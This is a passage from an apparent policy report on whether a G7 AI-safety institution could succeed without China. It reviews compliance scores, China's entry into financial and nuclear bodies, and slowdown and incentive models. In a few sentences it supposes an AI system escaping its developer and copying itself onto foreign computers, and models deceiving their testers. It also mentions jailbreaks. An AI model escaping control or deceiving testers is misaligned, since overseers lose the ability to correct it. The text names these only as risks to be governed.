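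Four weeks earlier, Canada's AI minister had told reporters that he was discussing a new safety organisation with these same colleagues, The Canadian Press reported. The October statement instead favours using existing arrangements, including the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD, the established standards bodies and an international network of government testing institutes. 春夏冬 explains that this suits Japan because it can bring a framework it already runs, whereas a new institution would reopen the contest over who designs and leads it. Each G7 country that has sponsored an AI initiative has a similar reason to prefer its own to a Canadian one.

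Less than three weeks later, France signed a stronger agreement outside the G7, the Paris Call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits its signatories to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. France, which held the G7 presidency, evidently found it easier to get these commitments from Bahrain and Norway than from the five G7 members that did not sign.

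### What the compliance scores measure

Defenders of the G7 can argue that its members at least keep their promises. Kirton, who works with the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, calls the G7 a "proven performer" on AI. He scores its members' compliance at 74 percent for their commitments on AI and quantum technology, and 91 percent for the digital commitments made at Kananaskis. The United States scored 76 percent on the first set and 84 percent on the second.

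To calculate the percentages, the researchers give each member a score for each commitment, with +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 percent and +1 becomes 100 percent. A government that partially complied with every commitment would therefore score 50 percent. A score of 74 percent corresponds to an average of 0.48, about midway between partial and full compliance. If no member had failed on any commitment, just under half the scores would be for full compliance and the rest for partial compliance.

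The 74 percent also covers more than AI. *G7 France* gives the same figure for 22 commitments on digital technology in general, going back to 2000, 18 years before the leaders first made a promise about AI. It is slightly below the G7's average of 78 percent for all subjects. The book's yearly figures do not quite fit the 74 percent. The lowest year is 72 percent, and 2000, 2023 and 2024 are at 94 percent or more. Even if every commitment from the other years had scored 72 percent, the average of the 22 would be above 75. The gap is small, but at least one of these numbers must be wrong or be calculated differently.

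The Kananaskis score rests on a small sample. The G7 Research Group chose 20 of the summit's 148 commitments to track, according to its *Interim Compliance Report on the 2025 Kananaskis Summit*. Six of the 20 concerned the digital economy, including one on workforce development for women. The six averaged 83 percent in December 2025. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) counted actions up to 1 June 2026, which gave governments five more months to raise the average.

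A more basic difficulty is that a government can comply by doing what it had already planned. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), lists how each member is carrying out the Kananaskis roadmap. Britain's entry includes an action plan launched in January 2025, five months before the summit. Germany's includes more than €3.5 billion invested since 2018. Japan's includes a law enacted in May 2025, and the American entry includes the export of American AI technology to partners. These programmes are real, and some are large, but the governments would very likely have pursued them without the Kananaskis summit.

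Testing whether the G7 can change what its members do would take a commitment that required members to give something up, such as a promise to delay a model that failed a joint test, or to consult the other six before cutting off their access to a model. The G7 has made no promise of either kind, so its compliance scores cannot show how members would behave if it did. The scores do show that governments seldom ignore the G7's texts altogether, even though the group is informal.

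### Which functions the G7 has performed

Set against the six functions that matter most for frontier AI, the record is uneven.

| Function | What G7 members have done together | What they have not attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Helped found GPAI, now part of the OECD's work | A regular assessment of frontier risks |
| Standards | Wrote the Hiroshima code and a public questionnaire | Binding requirements, or a threshold for stopping |
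| Testing before release | Asked developers to test, and discussed comparing methods | Joint tests of any model |
| Incident sharing | Called for coordination | A common system with agreed reporting rules |
| Emergency coordination | Discussed a high-level group | A standing arrangement for AI emergencies |
| Verification | Nothing | Inspections of developers or data centres |

The G7 has done best at work that a few officials can finish in a year and hand to someone else. It drafts texts well, and every presidency since Japan started the Hiroshima process has so far continued it. Italy added the reporting framework, Canada promoted it, and France welcomed a revised version. That continuity is an achievement for a group with no secretariat. It faces a harder test in 2027, when the presidency passes to a US government that opposes global regulation of AI.

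The functions in the lower half of the table need staff who stay on when the presidency changes and authority over companies that do not want to cooperate, and the G7 has neither. It could found a body with both, as it did with the Financial Action Task Force, whose members examine one another's laws against money laundering. The seven governments wanted the task force enough to submit to its examinations, but they have not yet agreed even to set up the high-level group on AI.

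## What happened to China in earlier bodies begun by a small Western group

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to start an AI institution in the G7 and admit China later. The G7 leaders created it in 1989, and China became a full member in 2007. Small, mostly Western groups also started two other financial bodies and three that deal with nuclear technology or missiles. China joined four of those five, between 10 and 34 years after they began. The members of the fifth have left China's application undecided since 2004.

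### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from using banks. According to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the sixteen founding members were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Australia. The G7 wanted the eight countries' expertise and the views of countries with a particular stake in the problem.

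Within a year the members agreed on forty Recommendations on how a country should detect, prevent and punish money laundering. The Recommendations are not a treaty, so the task force needed other ways to get governments to follow them.

One way is *mutual evaluation*. Assessors examine a country's laws and practice and rate it against each Recommendation. Other members can comment on the draft, the full membership discusses and approves the result, and a country with poor ratings has to report on how it is fixing the problems. The other way is *listing*. Since 2000 the task force has published the names of countries with serious weaknesses, whether or not they are members. Foreign banks then find it more expensive, or impossible, to do business with those countries. By February 2019 it had reviewed 81 countries and named 69, of which 44 had made the reforms and come off the list.

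The chance for its banks to expand abroad probably drew China in more than the list did. Only Myanmar, Nauru and Nigeria were still on the list when China became an observer in February 2005 (FATF, 2005). China's state banks had plenty of cash and wanted to grow overseas. *China approved to joint task force on money laundering* (2012), a repost of a June 2007 Associated Press story, explained that many regulators, including the US Federal Reserve, treated the task force's approval of a bank's home country as a key sign that the bank was sound. This is the news agency's explanation, not Beijing's, but it fits the timing.

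In late 2004 a European regulator called China's part in international efforts against money laundering "minimal", according to *FATF invite for China*, but officials of the Financial Action Task Force chose to engage with it. To become an observer, China promised to implement all the task force's Recommendations (by then forty, plus nine on terrorist financing) and to undergo a mutual evaluation. It could become a full member once it had successfully completed the evaluation.

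China passed its first law against money laundering in late 2006. On 11 June 2007 it issued detailed rules on how banks must report suspicious transactions, and less than three weeks later it joined the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Reuters' *China joins FATF anti-money laundering body* (2007) quoted the task force as praising China's progress while warning that "much work remains to be done in key areas".

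The ratings suggest that FATF interpreted "successfully" generously. China complied fully with 8 of the 49 Recommendations, largely or partly with 32, and not at all with 9, according to Civic Research Institute's *FATF Mutual Evaluation of China Finds Rapid Progress, But Significant Deficiencies* (2007). Britain, which FATF evaluated at about the same time, complied fully with 24. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of China* (2007) listed a lack of information about who really owned companies as a major shortcoming, and China had no separate mechanism for freezing terrorists' assets. The members still admitted China, but it then had to report on its progress at every plenary meeting, according to FATF's *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*.

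China had no say in the Recommendations it promised to follow when it joined the task force, but it has had a say in later changes. The members adopted a new version in 2012 and extended the standards to virtual assets in 2018. A Chinese official, Xiangmin Liu, became the task force's president for 2019–20. China became a full participant about as smoothly as anyone in the G7 could hope, though 18 years after the task force was founded.

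### Two financial bodies that opened after the 2008 crash

China's entry into the Financial Stability Board (FSB) went quite differently. The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors endorsed the board's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in Bonn in February 1999. Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's central bank, had recommended it, and the forum first met that April, according to the FSB. It brought together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and international institutions to look for weaknesses in the financial system. China was not a member for almost ten years.

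China was admitted to the Financial Stability Forum within months of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. That November, the G20's leaders called on the forum to enlarge. In March 2009 the forum decided to invite the eleven G20 countries it had left out, including China, India and Brazil, as Investment Executive reported. On the day of the London summit in April, FSB (2009) announced that the enlarged forum had become the Financial Stability Board, with a broader mandate.

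China joined without being evaluated first. Its duties began with membership, and included implementing twelve key international standards and undergoing periodic peer review. China had not written those standards, but it was a member by the time the board got its charter that September. Some inequality remained, as countries with larger economies and financial markets get more seats, and none of the board's six former chairs came from a country that joined in 2009.

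China also already belonged to the G20, so it was one of the governments that called for the forum to admit more members. It would lack that advantage in an AI body run by the G7. The Financial Stability Board, Carney's model for a technology stability board, can therefore support two opposite views. It can be seen as a G7 forum that began in 1999 and admitted China ten years later, or as a new board created in 2009, with China as a founding member, after the narrower forum had failed to prevent a crisis.

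The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, opened in the same month. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a different set of rich countries from the G7, established it at the end of 1974 after the failure of the German bank Herstatt, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A BIS press release of February 1975 confirms this and names the first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England. Brookings, in its July 2026 argument for enforceable AI standards, wrote incorrectly that the G7's leaders created the committee after the 2008 crisis. Basel III, a revised set of the committee's rules, did come after 2008.

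Central bankers already had the Basel Committee when the crisis came, and part of their response was to admit more countries. That offers a different lesson from Brookings' version, in which G7 leaders responded by quickly founding a new body. BIS's *Expansion of membership announced by the Basel Committee* (2009) names China, which had been outside the committee for 34 years, among seven countries invited in March. BIS's *Basel Committee broadens its membership* (2009) adds the rest of the G20 in June.

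The committee's rules had spread long before its membership expanded. Its 1988 accord required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted it, though most had no vote on it. Supporters of starting in the G7 expect AI standards to spread the same way. The accord shows that the first stage of their plan, the spread of rules, can work for a long time without the second, the widening of membership.

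The committee's chairman, Nout Wellink, said that new members would "help enhance the global reach and acceptance of our standards", Investment Executive reported. China joined in 2009 and the committee agreed on Basel III the next year, so Chinese regulators took part in the most important revision of the rules in years. The members would have had to rewrite the rules even without China, though, because the old ones had failed.

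### Two applications in 2004, with opposite results

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime are voluntary groups of governments that coordinate export controls on nuclear technology and missiles, respectively. Neither rests on a treaty, and both work by consensus. China applied to the nuclear group on 26 January 2004 and opened talks with the missile group on 10 February, according to Kerr and Boese in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. The nuclear group accepted China in May, but in October the missile group's members failed to agree on admitting it. Of all the precedents, this pair comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the applicant, the year and the type of body were the same.

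The nuclear group had included a rival of the West from the beginning. In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, then chose to hold a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters rather than a large public conference, but he and his advisers assumed that the Soviet Union should attend. They approached Moscow in October 1974, according to records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Moscow would be the only communist government in the room, but to make up for this they could tell it that the group was the core of a larger one that might include its allies.

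France was harder to persuade than the Soviet Union. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its diplomats did not want to look like members of a cartel of nuclear "haves". Kissinger persuaded them by promising that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts France had already signed, and that the meetings would be confidential. Seven countries (the present G7 without Italy, plus the Soviet Union) met in London in April 1975 and completed their guidelines that November. Seven more countries joined in 1976, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

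A small group that included the West's main adversary wrote its first rules in little more than a year, but only by limiting them to what its most reluctant member would accept. Canada wanted exporters to require buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but France blocked this. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. It resumed only after the Gulf War, when Western governments discovered how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced, and it then adopted the stricter requirement.

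Before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it committed itself to replacing informal administrative controls on nuclear exports with controls based in law, according to Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. China had a commercial reason to join. Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reports that it planned to spend up to $35 billion on 30 nuclear reactors within a decade, and that American officials tied nuclear trade to its export record and its membership. American companies wanted the contracts, so both governments stood to gain. Even so, some US officials privately opposed the application, including John Bolton, then an under secretary of state.

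The sceptics had some reason to worry about how China would interpret the rules. China insisted on building two reactors in Pakistan that the group's guidelines would have forbidden, arguing that it had announced them three weeks before joining. Other members were angry, although France had obtained much the same exemption for its own contracts in 1975.

The founders of the missile group were the seven G7 countries. They negotiated from 1983 to 1987 and agreed to restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Zaborsky writes that the founders saw China as a target of the controls because it was a communist state with long-range nuclear missiles. By the early 1990s China was selling missiles or their components to countries such as Pakistan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria, so the group could hardly stop the spread of missiles while China remained outside it.

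The United States mainly used sanctions to change Chinese behaviour, imposing them ten times by 2004. China made concessions on paper. It promised in November 2000 not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it issued export regulations that mirrored the group's guidelines and list of controlled items, according to DIIS, a Danish research institute. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, acknowledged that China had borrowed both.

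The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) did not admit China when they met in Seoul in October 2004. Shortly before the meeting, Washington had imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies, one of them specifically for spreading missile technology. "They're not there yet," a US official said of the Chinese afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Regime Puts Off China*. China Digital Times reported that the members did not take up the application at their next meeting, in Madrid in September 2005. US Assistant Secretary of State Paula DeSutter later testified that China's "irregular enforcement" of its own rules gave Washington deep reservations, according to the Arms Control Association. As of April 2026, the group had 35 members and China's application was still under review, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*.

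Defenders of the refusal can argue that China, as a member with a veto, could have blocked every later tightening of the rules, and that its conduct over the Pakistani reactors made this a reasonable fear. Zaborsky, writing just before the Seoul meeting, thought it riskier to leave China outside, where it had less to lose from selling missiles. Nobody can observe which risk was greater, because China has never been a member. It copied the rules and has had no vote on them for more than two decades.

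The rewards on offer may explain the different outcomes better than China's record does, since critics accused China of breaking its promises on both missile and nuclear exports. Beijing hoped that joining the missile group would bring permission to launch American satellites again and perhaps a part in the International Space Station. But a rocket that puts a satellite into orbit is much like a long-range missile, so by granting these rewards Washington would have given China the knowledge that the controls were meant to deny it. Selling reactors under inspection carried less of that risk.

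Admission might not have brought equal treatment either. Brazil joined the missile group hoping to modernise its failing space programme, and the United States pressed it to scale back its work on launch rockets. Zaborsky observed that Washington had come to divide the members into more and less trusted groups. China could have had a formal vote while the most valuable information and technology still went to others.

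### The atomic agency that the Soviet Union joined before the rules were final

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with the two-stage plan that some people now propose for AI. President Dwight Eisenhower suggested the agency in December 1953, and the Soviet Union at first responded dismissively. In May 1954 the United States told Moscow it would go ahead with or without Soviet participation. In early 1955 it began drafting a statute with Britain, France, and five uranium producers: Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The eight countries meant to agree on the text, establish the agency, and only then invite other states, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*.

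They never reached the second stage, because the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks in July 1955, before the statute was final. The American decision to press on may have helped by giving the Soviet Union more to lose by refusing. But Stalin had died in 1953 and relations were improving generally, so it is hard to know how much the decision mattered. In February 1956, Soviet, Czechoslovak, Indian and Brazilian diplomats joined the original eight in Washington, and the twelve finished a new draft in eight weeks. A conference of 82 states then supported the final text, and 70 of them signed it on 26 October 1956, according to *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*.

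The newcomers changed a good deal of the plan, but not its basic structure. The governing board grew from 16 seats in the first draft to 23. The agency moved closer to the United Nations, and at Soviet insistence it had to report security questions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. India got inspections limited to what was relevant to each project. It also devised the formula that gave the board's most secure seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, both worldwide and in each region.

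The American side still got most of what it wanted. Wadsworth (1956), who led the US delegation, reported to the secretary of state that the Soviet Union had dropped its demand for UN control of the agency. The few split votes on important points usually went nine to three, with India and Czechoslovakia on the Soviet side. He calculated that at least 13 of the 23 board members "can be counted on to work with the United States". Fischer found that some forty years later, every country with an assured seat in 1956 had kept it without a break except South Africa, which lost its seat from 1977 to 1995.

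The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency supports the worry that founders entrench themselves even when a rival joins early. The Soviet Union could not redesign the agency in 1956. But because it joined the talks before they ended, while the Americans still wanted its signature, it could bargain over the board, the reporting lines and the inspectors' powers.

The prospect of Soviet membership also affected the agency's purpose. Eisenhower had proposed a bank to which both superpowers would contribute nuclear material, gradually shrinking their stocks for weapons. When Moscow refused, the Americans saw little point in disarming alone and scaled the idea down to a clearing house that would match countries needing material with countries willing to supply it. They partly revived the bank once the Soviet Union joined the talks, though it achieved little in practice. Similarly, a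 G7 AI institution planned without China would probably be designed around what it could do without China, and might need to be redesigned, not just enlarged, if China joined.

Beijing took no part in this. Taiwan's government then represented China at the UN, and when the Soviet Union proposed a board seat for the communist government, the twelve rejected the proposal by nine to three. The People's Republic became a member only in 1984. It then benefited from India's formula because the formula identified the leading countries by their technology instead of naming them, so China could take one of the most secure seats without another country having to agree that it had lost its place.

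### Russia's seat in the G8

The G7 has enlarged itself only once since the 1970s, when it admitted Russia, largely to encourage the country's turn towards democracy and open markets after the Soviet collapse. Membership involved no evaluation and no set duties, so Russia joined without having to meet a standard, and it had no rule to appeal to when the other members suspended it in 2014 and met without it.

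Russia fared differently in the FATF, which put it on the first public list of uncooperative countries in 2000 and admitted it as a member by 2003, after it had reformed its laws. When the other seven members suspended Russia from the G8, the FATF's president was a Russian official, Vladimir Nechaev. While the G8 could not keep working with Russia, the FATF had done so as a technical body with its own members and procedures.

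That protection has limits. The task force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. China could reasonably worry that a crisis over Taiwan might cost it a seat in an AI institution, even if it had followed every rule on AI. The IAEA's statute partly addresses this worry, because it allows suspension only for persistently violating the statute or an agreement made under it. An AI body with a similar rule would be safer for China to join, though G7 governments might be uncomfortable working alongside a state at war with one of their friends.

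### What went with admission

| Body | Founders | Begun | China joined | Years of waiting | Were the rules reopened? | What made joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | The United States and seven partners wrote the first draft; twelve states, with the Soviet Union, finished it | 1957 | 1984 | 27 | Yes, for the Soviet Union and others before the founding; not for China | Nuclear cooperation and a leading seat on the board |
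| Basel Committee | Central bank governors of the Group of Ten | 1974 | 2009 | 34 | Yes, after the financial crisis | A vote on rules that Chinese banks faced anyway |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Six of the G7 countries and the Soviet Union | 1975 | 2004 | 29 | No | Reactor technology and trade |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | The G7 countries | 1987 | Not admitted; applied in 2004 | 39 so far | No | Hoped-for satellite launches and space projects |
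| Financial Action Task Force | The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight others | 1989 | 2007 | 18 | Not at entry; China took part in later revisions | Easier expansion abroad for Chinese banks |
| Financial Stability Forum, later Board | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors | 1999 | 2009 | 10 | The mandate and charter, but not the existing standards | A say in the response to the crisis |

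The median wait among the five bodies that admitted China was 27 years, but this overstates how closed they were, because China was poor and isolated for much of that time and did not ask to join. Once China wanted to join, it tended to get in quickly or not at all. Counting from when it applied or became an observer, the Nuclear Suppliers Group took four months to admit it and the FATF took 28 months. The Financial Stability Forum issued its invitation four months after the G20 called for one. The missile group has still not decided after 22 years.

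American support was indispensable. The United States backed or accepted every admission, and China has entered all six bodies except the missile group, where the United States objected. American support depended on whether the United States could offer China something without strengthening a military rival, as it could with reactors and bank licences but not with help on rockets.

The FATF admitted China despite nine failed ratings, and the nuclear group admitted it while a disputed sale to Pakistan was under way. In both cases, China had first changed its laws, or committed itself to changing them, in a way that other governments could check. It had done the same for missiles but was not admitted to the missile group, so legal reform helped but was not enough.

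The founders' purpose also mattered. The FATF targeted criminals, and the financial bodies tried to prevent crashes that could hurt everyone. The missile group's founders saw China as a country to keep technology from, and they found it hard to then accept it as a member. An AI coalition formed to deny China advanced chips would face the same difficulty. A body formed to test models for dangerous flaws would avoid it, unless the same governments ran both and used one to police the other.

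The founders did not rewrite their standards to win China over in any of these cases. China gained influence over the rules when something else forced a revision, such as the 2008 crisis or a new method of laundering money. Supporters of the two-stage plan can take comfort that rules do change and that latecomers take part when they do, but China had no control over the timing. The Soviet Union had more influence in 1956 because it joined while the text was still being negotiated.

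China joined the financial bodies late, and they worked reasonably well in the meantime. In the two nuclear bodies, where the danger lay in a rivalry between great powers, the Western governments brought in the Soviet Union before settling the rules. The missile group's founders settled the rules without it, and China is still outside the group. These cases give some support to starting an AI body in the G7 if its work resembles financial supervision, and to including China from the beginning if its work resembles arms control.

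### How far six cases can carry the argument

Six bodies are too few to prove any of this. If each were an independent trial of whether a Western club eventually admits China, and every rate of admission seemed equally likely beforehand, five admissions out of six would leave a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between about 48 and 95 percent. The cases are also not independent. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Forum opened to new members in the same month, in response to the same call from the G20, so they are closer to one decision than two.

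The choice of cases affects the result too. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which closed in 1994 without ever admitting China. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia but not China. With these two added, China would have been admitted to five bodies out of eight instead of five out of six. Both are export-control bodies, which strengthens the impression that groups dealing with sensitive technology are the slowest to admit outsiders.

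AI moves much faster than the fields in which these bodies worked. China spent 28 months as an observer at the FATF. At the doubling rate the UN's scientific panel estimated, AI agents would end a period that long handling software tasks 16 to 128 times as long as at the start. Over the ten years China waited to join the Financial Stability Board, the length of those tasks would double at least 17 times, and the models the founders wrote their rules for would be obsolete long before the wait ended. This could help China, since members would have to revise the rules often and a newcomer would soon have a chance to change them. But it also means that a plan to admit China "later" has to admit it within a year or two. Once China was seeking entry, it got in that quickly only at the nuclear group and in the 2009 widening.

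AI also involves a different kind of rivalry from finance. China gave up little of strategic value when it accepted financial standards, because weaker banks and more money laundering were not a way to overtake the United States. In AI, the two countries are competing to build the same capabilities that an institution might inspect or limit. The missile group had this problem, and an AI body would too if the reward for joining were access to frontier models or advanced chips. It could more easily offer warnings about dangerous flaws, or a promise that a model tested in China could be sold in G7 countries without being tested again.

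China's bargaining position has also changed since 2007. Its banks then needed approval from a body that Western regulators trusted, and China had no substitute to offer them. Today, people around the world already download Chinese AI models without asking any government, and Beijing is building its own organisation. The G7 would have to offer China more than it did in finance, but the United States is now less willing to share.

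## Whether rules made without China would reduce the risks

The financial bodies managed without China for years, but the missile group struggled without it. AI poses some problems that can be managed without China and others that are hard to manage without it. How much a G7 institution could achieve without China depends on how many developers must act responsibly to reduce a particular risk.

### Which risks a few countries can reduce alone

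In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted international problems by how countries' efforts combine. Some depend on *total effort*. Any country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions slows climate change a little, so a coalition of only some countries still makes some progress. Others depend on the *best single effort*, such as deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do for everyone. Others depend on the *weakest participant*, as smallpox did, because one country that let the disease spread could have undone its eradication everywhere else.

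The benefit of safety research depends on the best single effort. If a laboratory in London finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, it can publish the method, and developers in China can use it the next day. The same goes for a fix to widely used software or a vaccine against an engineered virus. The G7 countries could fund all of this now without anyone's permission, but they could not make a Chinese company adopt the method.

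The risk of accidents depends more on the total effort of all developers. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18 percent. If nine of them cut their own risk to 0.2 percent and the tenth changes nothing, the chance falls to just under 4 percent. Rules covering nine of the ten developers would be well worth having, although they could not bring the total below 2 percent while the tenth developer's risk stayed the same.

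Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he argues that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, "we still face almost as much risk". He had American companies in mind, but the argument applies to a Chinese one too. It holds if most of the danger comes from the leading developer, because the one that refused to slow down would soon be in the lead.

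The risk of deliberate misuse depends on the capable model with the weakest safeguards, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will answer. Strict rules for American models would still stop attackers who did not know about the alternatives or could not run them. The rules would also give defenders time to repair software before less protected models became as capable.

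Loss of control is harder to classify. A system that escaped its developer in one country could copy itself onto computers in others, so careful developers there would not be safe from it. But Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. If he is right, the best single effort could make up for the weakest, but only while the careful developers stayed ahead.

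Developers may also cut corners because they fear losing a race. Barrett treated agreements on what not to do as a separate problem, which he called mutual restraint. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would be better off stopping. The G7 could relieve much of this pressure, because most frontier developers are American and compete mainly with each other, but it could do nothing about the pressure that comes from China.

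### How far behind China is

A G7 institution that restrained its own developers could rely for a while on their lead over Chinese developers. Chan put that lead at several months or more in April 2026. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

These figures compare released models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger. The gap can be much smaller for particular skills. Anthropic found in June that a Chinese model could spot the same software flaws that had led the US government to cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that people who talk of a "lead" seldom specify which capability they mean, how large the advantage is or how long it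 will last. For example, China could be behind on model tests but ahead in putting AI into factories.

Part of China's progress depends on American models. According to Chan, Chinese laboratories have kept close through efficient engineering, smuggled chips, computers rented abroad and *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns. Chan adds that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain how good the Chinese models are.

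Users can also retrain the many Chinese models that are free to download to remove their safeguards. Chan reports that the US government's AI testing centre and others have found Chinese models weaker on basic safety features, such as resistance to *jailbreaks*, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. If Chinese laboratories keep publishing their best models, a dangerous skill that American companies keep behind safeguards will be available without them some months later, including inside the G7 countries. Strict rules for American models would delay such misuse by about as long as Chinese models trail American ones.

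Open release does make testing easier, because any government can test a published model thoroughly without China's consent. It can then warn hospitals or power companies about what it finds, but by then attackers have the model as well.

### What a nine-month slowdown would buy

Suppose G7 developers would reach some dangerous capability in month 12, and Chinese developers, who are six months behind, would reach it in month 18. The G7 then slows its companies by nine months. These numbers are illustrative, though a six-month gap is close to Epoch AI's average.

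| What happens | G7 developers reach the capability | Chinese developers reach it | Delay for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 18 | None |
| The G7 slows by three months | Month 15 | Month 18 | Three months |
| The G7 slows by six months | Month 18 | Month 18 | Six months |
| The G7 slows by nine months | Month 21 | Month 18 | Six months |
| The G7 slows by nine months and China by three | Month 21 | Month 21 | Nine months |

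The nine-month slowdown postpones the danger by six months. The last three months add no further delay, and they let a developer outside the rules reach that point first. In general, if the outside developer keeps its pace, a slowdown postpones the danger by its own length or by the length of the lead over that developer, whichever is shorter.

When China catches up depends on how the G7 spreads out its nine-month delay. If G7 companies stop work completely for nine months, Chinese developers catch up in month six and are three months ahead when the G7 companies restart. If the G7 companies instead work at half speed for 18 months, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so China catches up in month 12 and is also three months ahead by month 18.

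A six-month delay could help a good deal if researchers used it to find and publish better methods of control, or if companies used it to repair their software. It would help much less if the Chinese developer ignored those methods, because the first system with the dangerous capability would then be no safer than it would have been without the delay.

China's pace may change, however. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because the American models available for Chinese companies to copy would be less capable. In the table's last row, that effect delays China by three months and the world gets the full nine months. But Beijing might also spend more if it saw a chance to overtake the United States, and China would then catch up sooner. The outcome depends on how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models.

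### How a club can penalise outsiders

A G7 institution would last longer and achieve more if it gave China a reason to join. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus considered how to give countries a reason to join a climate agreement when each one benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own. He proposed a club whose members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would make staying out expensive, and countries could avoid it by joining.

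Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions and looked for clubs that no region would gain by leaving or joining. Without a tariff, the only stable clubs did very little to cut emissions. With tariffs of a few percent, most or all of the regions joined at a moderate carbon price of around $25 a ton. Stricter rules need stronger penalties. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region, because complying cost some regions more than the tariff did.

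An AI club could restrict access to chips, models and markets instead of using the tariff. Similar market pressure helped bring China into the Financial Action Task Force, because its banks wanted to expand abroad. But members of an AI club would find this penalty harder to maintain than a tariff. A tariff raises revenue for the government, while a ban on chip sales costs American companies money, so they will lobby to end it. China can also build its own chips, but it cannot replace foreign customers as easily.

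Nordhaus's club also admits any country that charges the carbon price, whereas a coalition that sought a lasting lead over China would offer China no comparable way to join.

### When China would gain by joining

China would be better off joining if this condition held:

*trust × (chips + models + markets) + safety > cost of compliance*

Chips, models and markets stand for the value of what members would provide beyond what China could get outside. Trust is the probability that members would keep providing it. Safety is the extra protection China would get because its membership made the rules work better, excluding the protection it would get anyway from other countries' restraint. The cost of compliance includes slower AI development, foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories and any military advantage China gave up.

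Suppose, for illustration, that access to chips is worth 60 to China, models 20 and markets 30, for a total of 110. Multiplying this by a trust level of 0.8 gives 88, so China would join a club whose rules impose a burden of 80. If Chinese chipmakers improve so much that access to foreign chips is worth only 45, the result falls to 76 and China stays out. The decision changes once the value of chip access falls below 50, even though American chips are still much better than Chinese ones at that point.

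The G7 could make up the difference by making compliance easier or raising trust. It could require less, or promise in writing that no member could cut off another without warning. Washington's June order and the trusted partners scheme make such a promise harder to believe. Evidence of danger could also change the result. If an accident in a Chinese laboratory raised the safety term from 0 to 10, the left side would rise from 76 to 86 and China would join.

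Some rules would demand too much of China for any plausible incentive to secure its compliance. A limit that froze today's gap would keep China permanently in second place, which Salib expects it to refuse. China could catch up if the limit instead set the same maximum for everyone.

### Have export controls raised or lowered American leverage?

Chip controls should give the United States bargaining power as long as China badly wants what they withhold. Anthropic credits the controls, along with American and allied innovation, for the democracies' large lead in computing power. The gap in planned spending is also large. According to Chan, four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone, while Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI developers, planned about $53 billion over three years.

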